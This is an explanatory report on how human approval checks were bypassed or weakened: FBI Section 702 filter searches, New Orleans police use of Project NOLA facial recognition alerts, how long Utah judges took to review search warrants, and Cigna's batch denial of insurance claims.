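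In its 2025 opinion, the court discussed other tools like the participants filter. Automatic alerts at the FBI marked messages as empty and may have involved searches. The FBI can't tell which marks the alerts made, so it doesn't know how many messages it kept for too long as a result. At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, analysts could search the data for identifiers the agency was tracking under a separate presidential order. They didn't have to confirm that each search met the legal standard. The government argued that the searches met the standard anyway, but the court found this argument not fully supported and asked for more information.

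### What the compliance rate leaves out

The Inspector General's compliance rate of 98.6% covers the year from 20 April 2024. The filter was in use without records for most of that year, so searches through it are missing from both the 9,089 that auditors reviewed and the 127 that they found broke the rules.

Official descriptions sometimes omit this limit. In the summary of the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal privacy watchdog, state that every FBI search for an American now gets three reviews. In the body, they limit this to every search "conducted and identified by FBI". The word "identified" matters because the FBI can't send auditors a search that its software didn't recognise.

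Homeland Security Newswire reports that FBI Director Kash Patel attributed his figure of over 99% compliance to "the FISA Court itself". He may have meant the figures in the 2025 opinion. In a review of 17 FBI divisions, 99.1% of 19,364 searches met the legal standard, although 11.6% failed in one division. Of 4,732 searches that users had marked as concerning Americans, 99.3% met the standard. These figures cover only recorded searches, and the court described the unrecorded ones a few pages later.

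The Justice Department lawyers concluded that filter searches for Americans probably broke the rules on approval, written reasons and records, because the software did not prompt users for any of them. Almost every such search therefore violated the procedural rules, whether or not the user had good grounds for it.

Suppose staff had used the filter on Americans 1,000 times during the review year (an invented figure). Adding these searches would lower the overall compliance rate from 98.6% to 88.8%, because none had approval. If 1% of the 1,000 lacked good grounds, the share of all searches that met the legal standard would fall only from 99.3% to 99.2%. If 20% lacked good grounds, it would fall to 97.3%. The real effect is unknown because nobody has published the number of filter searches or the share that lacked good grounds.

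The Justice Department lawyers thought that most, but not necessarily all, of the filter searches would have met the legal standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed that search. This is plausible because everyone on the filter's menu had been in contact with a target, which is a common reason for a proper search. But a hacker may also write to his landlord, and a foreign official may write to an American journalist. Picking out the journalist's messages would have required the Deputy Director's approval. The lawyers accepted that staff might have made such searches but found no information showing that they had. This is only weak reassurance, because there was no record of individual uses to examine.

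Because records are missing, the number of improper searches is unknown, and it was not necessarily large. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) told senators that the number of searches through the filter and their rate of violations "remain unknown", and that the true total of searches for Americans may be much higher than the published figure. She directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance.

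The gap also makes the 2024 fall in the number of FBI searches for Americans harder to interpret. Staff who didn't want to fill out the new approval form could have used the filter instead, which would have reduced the count without reducing the searching. There is no evidence that they did so, and the filter could replace only searches for people in contact with a known target. Once the FBI restored the filter, its uses on Americans should have been counted, which might explain part of the rise of about a third in 2025.

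Recorded searches in the sensitive categories, such as politicians, journalists and religious figures, rose much faster, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it had not formally studied why, but thought the likely reasons were operational need and users' greater familiarity with the rules. The FBI could count how many of the 839 searches came through the filter to test whether it contributed to the rise.

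The restored filter could also help estimate what happened during the unrecorded months. The FBI should now be able to see how often staff select an American, and auditors can check how many of those selections meet the legal standard. Applying these rates to the earlier months would give a rough figure, but it would probably understate the earlier use, because staff who must get an attorney's approval are likely to select fewer Americans and to have better grounds when they do.

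### The reported ruling of March 2026

The ruling of 17 March 2026 is classified, so the public knows its contents only through journalists, officials and politicians. The American Prospect (2026) relays a New York Times report that the court told intelligence agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to follow the rules on searches for Americans. The Times had obtained unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress. If its account of the order came from those talking points, it is better evidence than an anonymous leak, because the administration had no reason to exaggerate a ruling against it.

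Other details are less certain. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) relays the Times's report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the ruling affects the FBI, the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). It also quotes Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, who wrote that the ruling raised serious concerns about the FBI. Massie isn't neutral, because he was explaining his vote against renewing the law, but he had read the ruling.

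According to IBTimes UK, the Times also reported the court's reasoning that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search of that person. If this is accurate, the court adopted a broader principle than the Justice Department's 2025 finding, which relied on the filter running a new query on the stored messages. A programmer could avoid the new query by writing a filter that hides the hacker's other 3,986 messages, and the agent would see the same 14. A rule based on what the user does would cover both filters.

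It is unclear from the press accounts how these filters relate to the one the FBI had already repaired. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes another, similar tool that the FBI used "seemingly with DOJ's blessing". This is the Brennan Center's reading of articles in the Times and the Washington Post, and it can't be checked until the government publishes the ruling.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has also warned of a secret legal interpretation that he expects would shock Americans. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports, citing sources, that this warning concerns a different classified opinion, so it isn't evidence about the filters.

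The Justice Department is appealing the March ruling, according to the Times, and no result was public by late October 2026.

### A corrected mistake or a systemic violation

The privacy board's staff treat the participants filter as a problem that the government found and fixed. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post in favour of renewing the law, summarises their account. The filter was a menu that narrowed results, and nobody at first considered this a separate search. The Justice Department later decided that it was one, so the FBI now records and restricts it.

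The staff report doesn't have the authority of a full board. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum, but it had only one when the report came out, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report appeared on 2 April, a week before the Times revealed the ruling on other filters.

The Brennan Center calls the same filter the FBI's "evasion" of the 2024 Act and argues that the FBI systemically violated the law. It sees the 2026 ruling as evidence that the violations continued and spread to other agencies, where any abuses would probably go undetected.

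The board's staff have the better explanation of how the problem with the participants filter arose. Justice Department lawyers reported it to the court themselves, and no public evidence shows that anyone built the menu to avoid approval or kept using it for that reason. "Evasion" is therefore too strong. "Systemic" is fair if it means that the software left out the required steps whenever a user selected an American, however honest the user was, but that doesn't show that users often selected people without good grounds.

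The same explanation is less convincing for the filters in the 2026 ruling. By February 2025, the Justice Department had told the court that selecting a participant was a search. If agencies were still using similar filters without approval or records a year later, they had either failed to check their other software or decided those filters were legally different. The appeal suggests the government disputes at least part of the court's view. Even if it does so in good faith, the searches made in the meantime would still be missing from the records.

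The Brennan Center wants Congress to require a warrant or similar court order before agents can access Americans' messages in this data. A warrant rule that covered only searches could have failed in the same way as attorney approval, because agents would have no reason to ask a judge before clicking on a menu that nobody counts as a search. A rule about access would be harder to bypass, but the software would still have to detect when an agent is about to read an American's messages.

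### The missed deadline and the lapse of the law

The government must publish a ruling of this kind, or an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions, within 180 days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, released the March 2025 opinion with redactions on day 178 (ODNI, 2025). The government missed the 13 September deadline for the 2026 ruling.

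The Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the ruling to be published by 15 May. In July, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that he expected the government to meet the legal deadline. On 26 October, Wyden and fellow Democratic senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of illegally hiding the ruling, which they said documents "serious abuses". They demanded its release and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. According to IBTimes UK, the ruling was still secret on 27 October.

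Wyden and Schiff suggest that the administration wants Congress to renew the law while "keeping Congress and the public in the dark". The delay is well established, but they are inferring the motive. The administration had sent members of Congress talking points and some had read the ruling, so they weren't entirely in the dark. The appeal might explain some caution about publishing the full text, but it is a poor reason to withhold a summary.

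The government's public statements give the senators' suspicion some support. It published the fact sheet giving the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9% eight days after the ruling. WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings. The percentage may be correct for the searches it covers, but it might leave out searches run with the tools the court had just objected to. A reader of the fact sheet would not learn about that objection.

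The ruling was still secret when Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. The House had rejected a short extension the day before by 218 votes to 198, after Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte was acting head of the intelligence agencies, so the lapse cannot be attributed to the filters alone. It had little immediate effect because collection continues under the court's March order. Communications companies that refuse to hand over messages risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

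Reform campaigners expect supporters of the law to try to renew it through the annual defence bill after the November elections. On the day of the senators' letter, 23 civil liberties groups asked congressional leaders not to renew it while the ruling remains secret.

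## Facial recognition alerts outside the approval rules in New Orleans

City rules in New Orleans required a supervisor to approve each police face search, but a private organisation called Project NOLA sent matches straight to officers' phones for about two years. Project NOLA owned the software, whereas the FBI controlled the software used for its unrecorded searches.

### What the 2022 rules required

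New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020)). In July 2022, after a rise in homicides, the city council reversed the ban. Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) reports that the new rules limited the software to investigations of 39 violent crimes, from murder and rape to stalking and attacks on police officers.

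The council added further conditions on 4 August. The first draft required a judge or magistrate to approve each request. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the judges objected that they didn't understand the technology well enough, and the council dropped the requirement. That left the decision to police supervisors.

The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), which puts the ordinance into practice, sets out the steps for a search. A detective with a picture of an unknown man who shot somebody, for example, must fill in a form that counts as a sworn statement. She names the crime and certifies that she has exhausted all other reasonable means of identifying him, which only urgent circumstances excuse her from trying first. Her immediate supervisor must approve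 the request, and the department's intelligence unit must verify that it follows the rules. Trained examiners at a state-run centre in Baton Rouge then compare the picture with a database and return a match only if at least two of them agree. A match alone doesn't justify an arrest.

The policy also bans using facial recognition "as a surveillance tool". It defines surveillance as observing or analysing the movements, behaviour or actions of identifiable people. A supervisor could therefore approve a search to identify the gunman, but not the use of a system to watch the streets for him.

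Within 30 days, the detective must report how she used the technology and whether it helped. For each request, the department must record the officer, the approving supervisor, the crime, the suspect's age, gender and race, and whether the search led to a match or an arrest. The chair of the council's Criminal Justice Committee receives a report every quarter.

On the same day in August 2022, the council also gave itself the power to demand monthly data on police requests for video from two surveillance hubs run by government agencies. The Lens's article on the vote doesn't mention a similar power covering requests to Project NOLA, whose network already had about 4,000 cameras.

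### What the Washington Post found

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It connects cameras on bars, shops, homes and churches to one control room. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (May 2025) revealed that some of these cameras were comparing every passing face with a watchlist. When the software found a match, an app showed officers the person's name and location. They looked the person up, went there and tried to make an arrest.

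One detective investigating a phone snatching sent Lagarde stills of the suspect, and Lagarde searched older footage for the same clothes until he found a clearer view of the face. Facial recognition then produced a possible name, and the detective found matching photographs and tattoos on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted police. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the facial recognition.

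The main figures from the investigation vary in how well the evidence supports them.

| Figure | Basis | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to police ran from early 2023 to April 2025 | The Post's reporting and an email from the police chief | The end date is firm, but Lagarde has dated the start to 2022 |
| More than 200 of about 5,000 cameras matched faces | The Post; Lagarde told other reporters about 200 | Consistent, though Lagarde is the main source |
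| At least 34 arrests | Project NOLA's Facebook posts | Unverified |
| At least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes | Police reports, court records and Facebook posts | Better documented, but a minimum |
| None of the cases in reports to the council | The department's own reports | Strong |

The 34 arrests could be an undercount, because Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of his successful matches. But a police sergeant told the Post that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates his technology's role. Arrests are a poor measure of how much the system scans, since Lagarde says it produces hundreds of matches on a busy day, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

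The approved process had helped in only one case that led to an arrest since October 2022, according to records police gave the council. If all 34 arrests attributed to Project NOLA are genuine, the council's reports covered one of 35 arrests involving facial recognition. Investigators had complained that the approved process was slow and often found no match, which gave them a reason to avoid it.

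### The supervisor whom nobody asked

The approval step failed because nobody sent the supervisor a request. Lagarde ran the search and the result went directly to the officer, which also bypassed the sworn statement, the second examiner and the report to the council.

If a supervisor had signed every form without reading it, each search would still have left a form listing a crime, a name and a date. An auditor could have noticed approvals for nonviolent crimes and questioned the supervisor, and the department could have given supervisors more time or replaced the careless ones. Those remedies would have done nothing about Project NOLA, because nobody asked supervisors to approve its alerts. The judges whom the council originally wanted as approvers wouldn't have been asked either.

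Asking for approval would not have made the live alerts lawful, because the rules banned them altogether. But a supervisor might have approved a search to identify the phone thief, if the crime was on the list and other methods had failed.

### Was it only a tip?

Jason Williams, the city's chief prosecutor, compared Lagarde to a neighbour who sees a crime from her window and phones the police. Officers don't need a supervisor's approval to take such a call. On this view, a private citizen used facial recognition and told the police the result, so the police didn't use it themselves.

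The comparison is reasonable if Lagarde spots someone on his own initiative and calls the station, but not in the phone case, where a detective supplied the pictures and asked for help. Police policy requires all requests for "use of or access to" facial recognition software to go through the intelligence unit, and doesn't exempt software that somebody else owns. A detective who asks Lagarde to identify a face is making such a request. An officer who installs an app to receive matches is also taking a more active part than one who answers a call.

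The policy is less clear about unsolicited tips. One paragraph requires the intelligence unit's approval before an officer asks another jurisdiction, the state or a federal agency for a face search, but it doesn't mention private organisations. The surveillance ban applies to what the police department does, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover Lagarde's cameras.

A police spokesman told the Post that the department doesn't own, rely on, manage or condone the use of Project NOLA's AI systems. It is hard to accept that the department doesn't rely on them, since it also confirmed that some officers had installed the app. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police chief, supported live facial recognition but wanted the city to run it because, as she later told NPR, privacy can't be controlled "through private enterprise".

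Lagarde says his system is more accountable than a government one because the people who host his cameras can unplug them. He also says he asks police for a case number with every facial recognition request. A case number shows that an investigation exists, but not that the crime is on the city's list or that the detective has tried other methods. A bar owner can switch off a camera, but Lagarde decides who is on the watchlist. By December 2025 it held about 250 people, including some he was tracking on his own initiative although no agency wanted them.

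### The pause and what followed

On 8 April 2025, Kirkpatrick emailed Lagarde to tell him to turn off the automatic alerts until she was sure they were legal. She said a captain had identified the problem during a review. The email came more than a month before the Post's article, although ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the suspension as following the Post's investigation. But the Post had been requesting records since February, so the prospect of publicity may have influenced the decision.

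The pause stopped the app, but facial recognition matching continued. Alerts still went to Project NOLA's staff, who phoned, texted and emailed police with the locations of wanted people. In December 2025, Lagarde was still sending what he called "unsolicited" tips.

Kirkpatrick asked the council to permit live alerts, and it considered a proposal to allow them. According to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*, the proposal would have let police look for wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes, with quarterly reports to the council. Opponents feared that state or federal authorities would demand the data for immigration enforcement, and the magazine Bolts reported that they pointed to a new state law, Act 399. The council postponed the vote several times, and by December the proposal had stalled, leaving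 the 2022 rules in force.

Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy* reports Project NOLA's claim that police requests for footage fell by nearly 80% after May 2025, when supervisors allegedly warned officers that they could face discipline. If the figure is right, the warnings had a strong but poorly targeted deterrent effect. The figure covers ordinary video of crime scenes, which officers were free to request, so the warnings probably stopped many proper requests.

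Some officers carried on. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union describes emails from November 2025 in which they sent Lagarde photographs of suspects to find with facial recognition (Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*). Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who obtained the emails through public records requests, filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying that sending a request wasn't a "use" of facial recognition. This is a poor reading of the policy, because the approval process begins with a request.

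Stanley concludes that the practice probably continued into 2026, but he says he has no proof, as Wollenweber has received no records from after November. On 5 November, Lagarde emailed a detective that he had "reactivated" her account, but he may have meant access to ordinary video rather than facial recognition alerts. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that Project NOLA cut off the department's live camera access in September, because police had given footage of a homicide to a television company, and restored it after a meeting with Kirkpatrick on 4 November.

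The state has used the system without restricting it. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that Project NOLA kept sending face matches to Louisiana State Police and federal agencies, a practice the city's rules for its own police don't cover.

Courts have had little chance to examine the practice, because a defendant can't challenge a face match that the police report leaves out. The city's chief public defender also says that Project NOLA, as a private body, doesn't have to give its matches to the defence. The man who took the phone was charged with robbery and pleaded guilty to theft.

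### How outsiders found out

The police had kept quiet about the system, and the council's reports didn't show the alerts. Reporters found them by comparing police reports and court records with Project NOLA's Facebook posts, where Lagarde, the system's operator, had publicised some of his successes.

These sources show that the practice existed but not how often it went wrong. Lagarde had no reason to post about an officer who stopped the wrong man, and a stop that didn't end in an arrest might not appear in a court file. In 2025 Kirkpatrick announced a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests followed and how often the matches were wrong. Project NOLA's own record of alerts, if it kept one, would be the best place to start. Wollenweber (2025) reports in *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* that the police department claimed to have no records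 of using facial recognition.

### Rules for systems that police don't run

A rule that covers private systems would have to apply to what an officer asks for or receives, whoever owns the cameras. A New Orleans Police Department draft, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, partly does this. It would require written approval from a lieutenant or more senior officer for most uses, and a log entry for requests made through "any outside entity". It would also drop the ban on surveillance and let police use facial recognition to locate people in certain cases.

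The draft still mainly covers requests, so Lagarde could keep sending unsolicited tips. Requiring approval before an officer reads a text message makes no sense, and an officer who learns that an armed man is around the corner can't wait for a lieutenant. The rule could instead let officers respond to urgent tips at once, provided they record within a day who sent the tip and whether software had matched the face. For other tips, a supervisor could first decide whether officers should act on them.

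Asking how the sender identified the person also matters when the information comes from someone other than Project NOLA. In *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (The Lens, 2026), a man who works with a local youth charity writes that a casino's facial recognition wrongly linked him to a crime and that the casino passed the information to police. This is his own account, but it describes another search that no police supervisor would have reviewed beforehand.

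A supervisor who reviews each tip still does not control who is on the watchlist. The city could require Project NOLA to submit its watchlist for approval and open its alert records to an auditor, who could compare them with the police log. The city has some leverage because, according to Stanley, the police let Project NOLA put cameras on city property. Lagarde could refuse and keep only the cameras on private buildings, but the city could then forbid its officers to act on his matches except in emergencies.

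In October 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted for a ban instead. The ordinance would prohibit third-party surveillance cameras, and any surveillance camera whose footage could be shared with a vendor or another government agency. WFIU News' *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026) reports that the ordinance, which still needed the mayor's signature, covers only the city, so the state police and the university's police can keep their licence plate readers. A New Orleans ordinance would probably have the same limit, and Lagarde could still send matches to the state police.

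In August 2026 the New Orleans council extended its reporting rules to police drones, requiring quarterly public reports, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). A month later Bruce Reilly, a campaigner, claimed in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) that police were recording barely any information about nearly all of their drone flights. If he is right, the new reports will have the same weakness as the old ones on facial recognition, even though the police fly the drones themselves.

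## Measured sign-off times for search warrants and insurance denials

In New Orleans, supervisors never saw the requests that the rules required them to approve. Even when an approver receives a request, a signature alone doesn't show whether he read it, but software sometimes records how long he took. It has recorded these times for Utah judges who approve police searches, and for doctors who approved refusals of payment at Cigna, an American health insurer.

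### How Utah's system times a judge

American police generally need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. An officer makes the case in a sworn affidavit, and no one represents the person the police want to search. To approve the warrant, the judge must find probable cause, which means a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

In Utah, officers apply for warrants online by filling in a template, and the system alerts an on-call judge by text or email at any hour (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. They had timings for nearly every application, but they had the text only of approved applications because the state doesn't keep the others for long.

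The system records, to the second, when a judge first opens an application and when he decides it. The researchers know of no other state that records the opening time. Without it, an application that sat in a queue for two hours would look the same as one that a judge studied for two hours.

The recorded time usually overstates the time spent reading because it includes interruptions, such as phone calls, and the time a judge spends editing the warrant or giving a reason for refusing it. It excludes time spent learning about the case before opening the file, for example in a call from the officer, though the researchers understand from judges that such conversations are rare. Some judges also said the system had logged them out during a review, which would make some recorded times too short if it restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this but concede that their data might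 not show it.

### Three minutes or twelve

| Outcome | Number | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Mean, without 17 extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges finished 3,684 warrant reviews, more than one in ten, in a minute or less. Online applications probably didn't cause this speed, because researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings in person for a 1985 study found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

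On first submission, judges approved 89.9% of warrant applications and denied 6.2%, and officers withdrew the other 3.9%. Officers revised and resubmitted many of the rest, and judges eventually approved 97.0%. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved just over 93% at first and 98.1% in the end. The approval requirement stopped about 3% of the searches that officers applied for and delayed another 7%. These figures can't include searches that officers never applied for because they expected a refusal.

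The Utah courts dispute the study. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes their statement that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That figure and the study's three minutes could both be right, because the courts' figure appears to be a mean and the study's is a median, although KSL calls it an average. If a judge spends 2, 3, 3 and 40 minutes on four applications, the median is 3 minutes and the mean is 12. The study's mean was 9 minutes without the 17 extreme cases and almost 23 minutes with them.

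Earlier state figures show the same pattern. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported an average of about eight minutes for nearly 9,400 warrants, although judges had approved almost 60% of them in less than three minutes. The median is the better guide to how judges handle a typical request, since a long review of one warrant doesn't help the person named in another. The courts also say they told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers didn't correct them. The statement KSL quotes doesn't identify the errors, so outsiders can't judge how much they matter.

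### Could the judges have read the applications?

The median approved affidavit had 979 words, and the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. Reading that many words in that time requires a speed of about 345 words a minute. Adults read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, though judges are probably faster with legal documents. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved.

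Skimming can be reasonable, because about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, such as descriptions of the officer's training and experience. The facts of the case take up a median of 465 words, though the true figure is probably a little higher because the software that picked out the facts tended to miss some. An average adult could read 465 words in just under two minutes. That leaves less than a minute to weigh the facts and issue the warrant, which a judge who has seen hundreds of similar cases might manage.

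Judges suggested to the researchers that simple or repeated requests explained the speed. The most common simple request is for a blood test on a suspected drunk driver, where the evidence disappears as the body breaks down the alcohol. Judges approved these in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, but leaving them out raised the median only to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Leaving out resubmitted applications added three seconds, and leaving out applications whose wording closely matched another's lowered the median slightly.

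Longer affidavits also got little extra time. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But in a further analysis that allowed for differences between judges, districts and types of warrant, 600 more words added about a minute of review.

The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. They thought most were justified but found several with thin or missing grounds. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two suspects without explaining in the affidavit why DNA would help.

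The researchers then read 40 of the 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit had nearly 2,700 words, so he would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant didn't name the owner, so as written it covered any phone of that description.

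### Differences between judges

About half of the judges had a median approval time of three minutes or less, and twenty had a median of two minutes or less. In the most extreme cases, a judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. Some judges approved nearly everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%. Most judges refused at least 4% or 5%.

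These approval rates are less certain than the times. The records don't name the judge who refused an application, so the researchers inferred it from shift patterns, which they couldn't do in two of the eight districts. Several officers also said they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers save their weak requests for lenient judges, those judges see worse applications than their colleagues and still approve more of them, so the real difference in strictness would be larger than it appears.

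Judges who had been prosecutors were less likely than other judges to approve a warrant, which surprised the researchers. These judges may know better where affidavits tend to go wrong, but the study can't establish the cause.

Workload probably explains some of the speed. In the district that includes Salt Lake City, officers submitted about 15 applications a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one on-call judge two and a half hours, on top of arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions. Utah has about half as many trial judges per resident as the national average. The researchers suggest hiring more judges or creating specialist posts for warrant review. Either change would give approvers time to read applications but wouldn't ensure that they spent it reading.

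### Batch denials at Cigna

At Cigna, a doctor's signature authorised the refusal of payment, and a doctor who disagreed with a proposed denial would have had to stop it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in a joint 2023 investigation based on internal records and interviews with former staff.

Cigna's PxDx list, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, set out the tests and procedures the company accepted for each illness. Software compared each claim with the list and marked mismatches for denial. Company doctors, known as medical directors, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 at a time.

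Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, according to a company scorecard.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't prevent anyone from getting care. In court, Cigna argued that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

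ProPublica has the stronger evidence on whether a doctor examined the claims, which doesn't depend on whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He was defending PxDx as efficient, so he had no obvious reason to invent this. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

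Because signing cost so little, Cigna also denied claims it would otherwise have paid. An ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for the test, and expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Individual review would have cost more than that, so the expense of review had protected patients from these denials until batch signing made it avoidable.

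### The lawsuits and the new laws

Six patients are suing Cigna in California on behalf of a proposed class of members. They accuse it of denying claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the specific plan terms that entitled them to payment (Thomson Reuters, *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*).

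The judge let three of the six plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had engaged in unfair competition and breached its duty to act in members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. He did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides had arranged to question Cigna's witnesses jointly with the lawyers in a similar case in Connecticut.

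Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. Newer laws are meant to stop insurers from leaving that decision to software. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other qualified professional decide that care isn't medically necessary. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

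The Arizona wording is more useful because an insurer could argue that a doctor who signs a batch has made the decision, but not that he has reviewed each denial. To enforce either law, regulators would need records of whether the doctor opened the file and how long he spent on it. Cigna tracked how many claims each doctor cleared to measure productivity, and a regulator could use the same kind of data to find doctors who signed denials without really reviewing them.

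### What a short review proves

An approver who signs off too quickly to have taken in the necessary information can't have examined the request properly. No doctor can assess a patient's need for a test in 1.2 seconds without opening the file. The Utah judge who approved a 2,700-word affidavit in 46 seconds may have read part of it, but he can't have read all of it.

A list of codes can't include everything that matters about a patient, which weakens the best defence of PxDx, that doctors could have examined the list instead of each claim. If they had checked carefully that a test is never useful for a certain illness, the software would only be applying their judgement, and a second review would add little. But Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 vitamin D test, which confirmed the deficiency his doctor had suspected. The Cigna doctor's signature on the refusal implied a judgement about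 this patient that nobody had made. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test medically necessary.

Judges in Utah typically review a warrant request in three minutes. An experienced judge can check a strong, familiar request in that time, but might miss a gap in an unusual one. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds checking some military targets, and whether that was enough also depends on what they had to check.

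A long review doesn't prove that the judge read the file, because he may have left it open while he did something else. A minimum review time would achieve little for the same reason. De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that it would make officers wait longer but might not make judges read more.

Police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in 2020 while carrying out a warrant to search her home. According to the researchers, investigations later found that officers had lied under oath to get it. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes, which is a reason to doubt that she studied them, but a judge can miss a false statement even when reading carefully.

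### Better measures than time

Researchers who counted search warrant refusals in Utah found that some judges approved nearly every request while colleagues refused a fifth. Comparing approvers who handle similar requests is more informative than the overall refusal rate. For insurance claims, ProPublica could not establish how many PxDx approved and how many it sent to doctors for denial, and no published figure shows how often a doctor stopped a denial.

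Amendments show that an approver found something to correct. The American surveillance court has counted the changes it prompted, but nobody can do this properly for Utah's warrant applications. About 70% of the applications rejected at first were later approved. Some officers may have added missing facts, while others may have changed a few words or waited for another judge. Checking what changed would require the rejected versions, and state agencies gave the researchers different answers about how long they keep these, from about three weeks to six months.

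Questions to the applicant would be good evidence that an approver paid attention, particularly if the answer changed the decision. Neither the Utah study nor the reporting on Cigna includes a count of them. An electronic system could require approvers to send their questions through it, and could store the questions with the request. However, approvers who had to show that they asked questions might start asking pointless ones.

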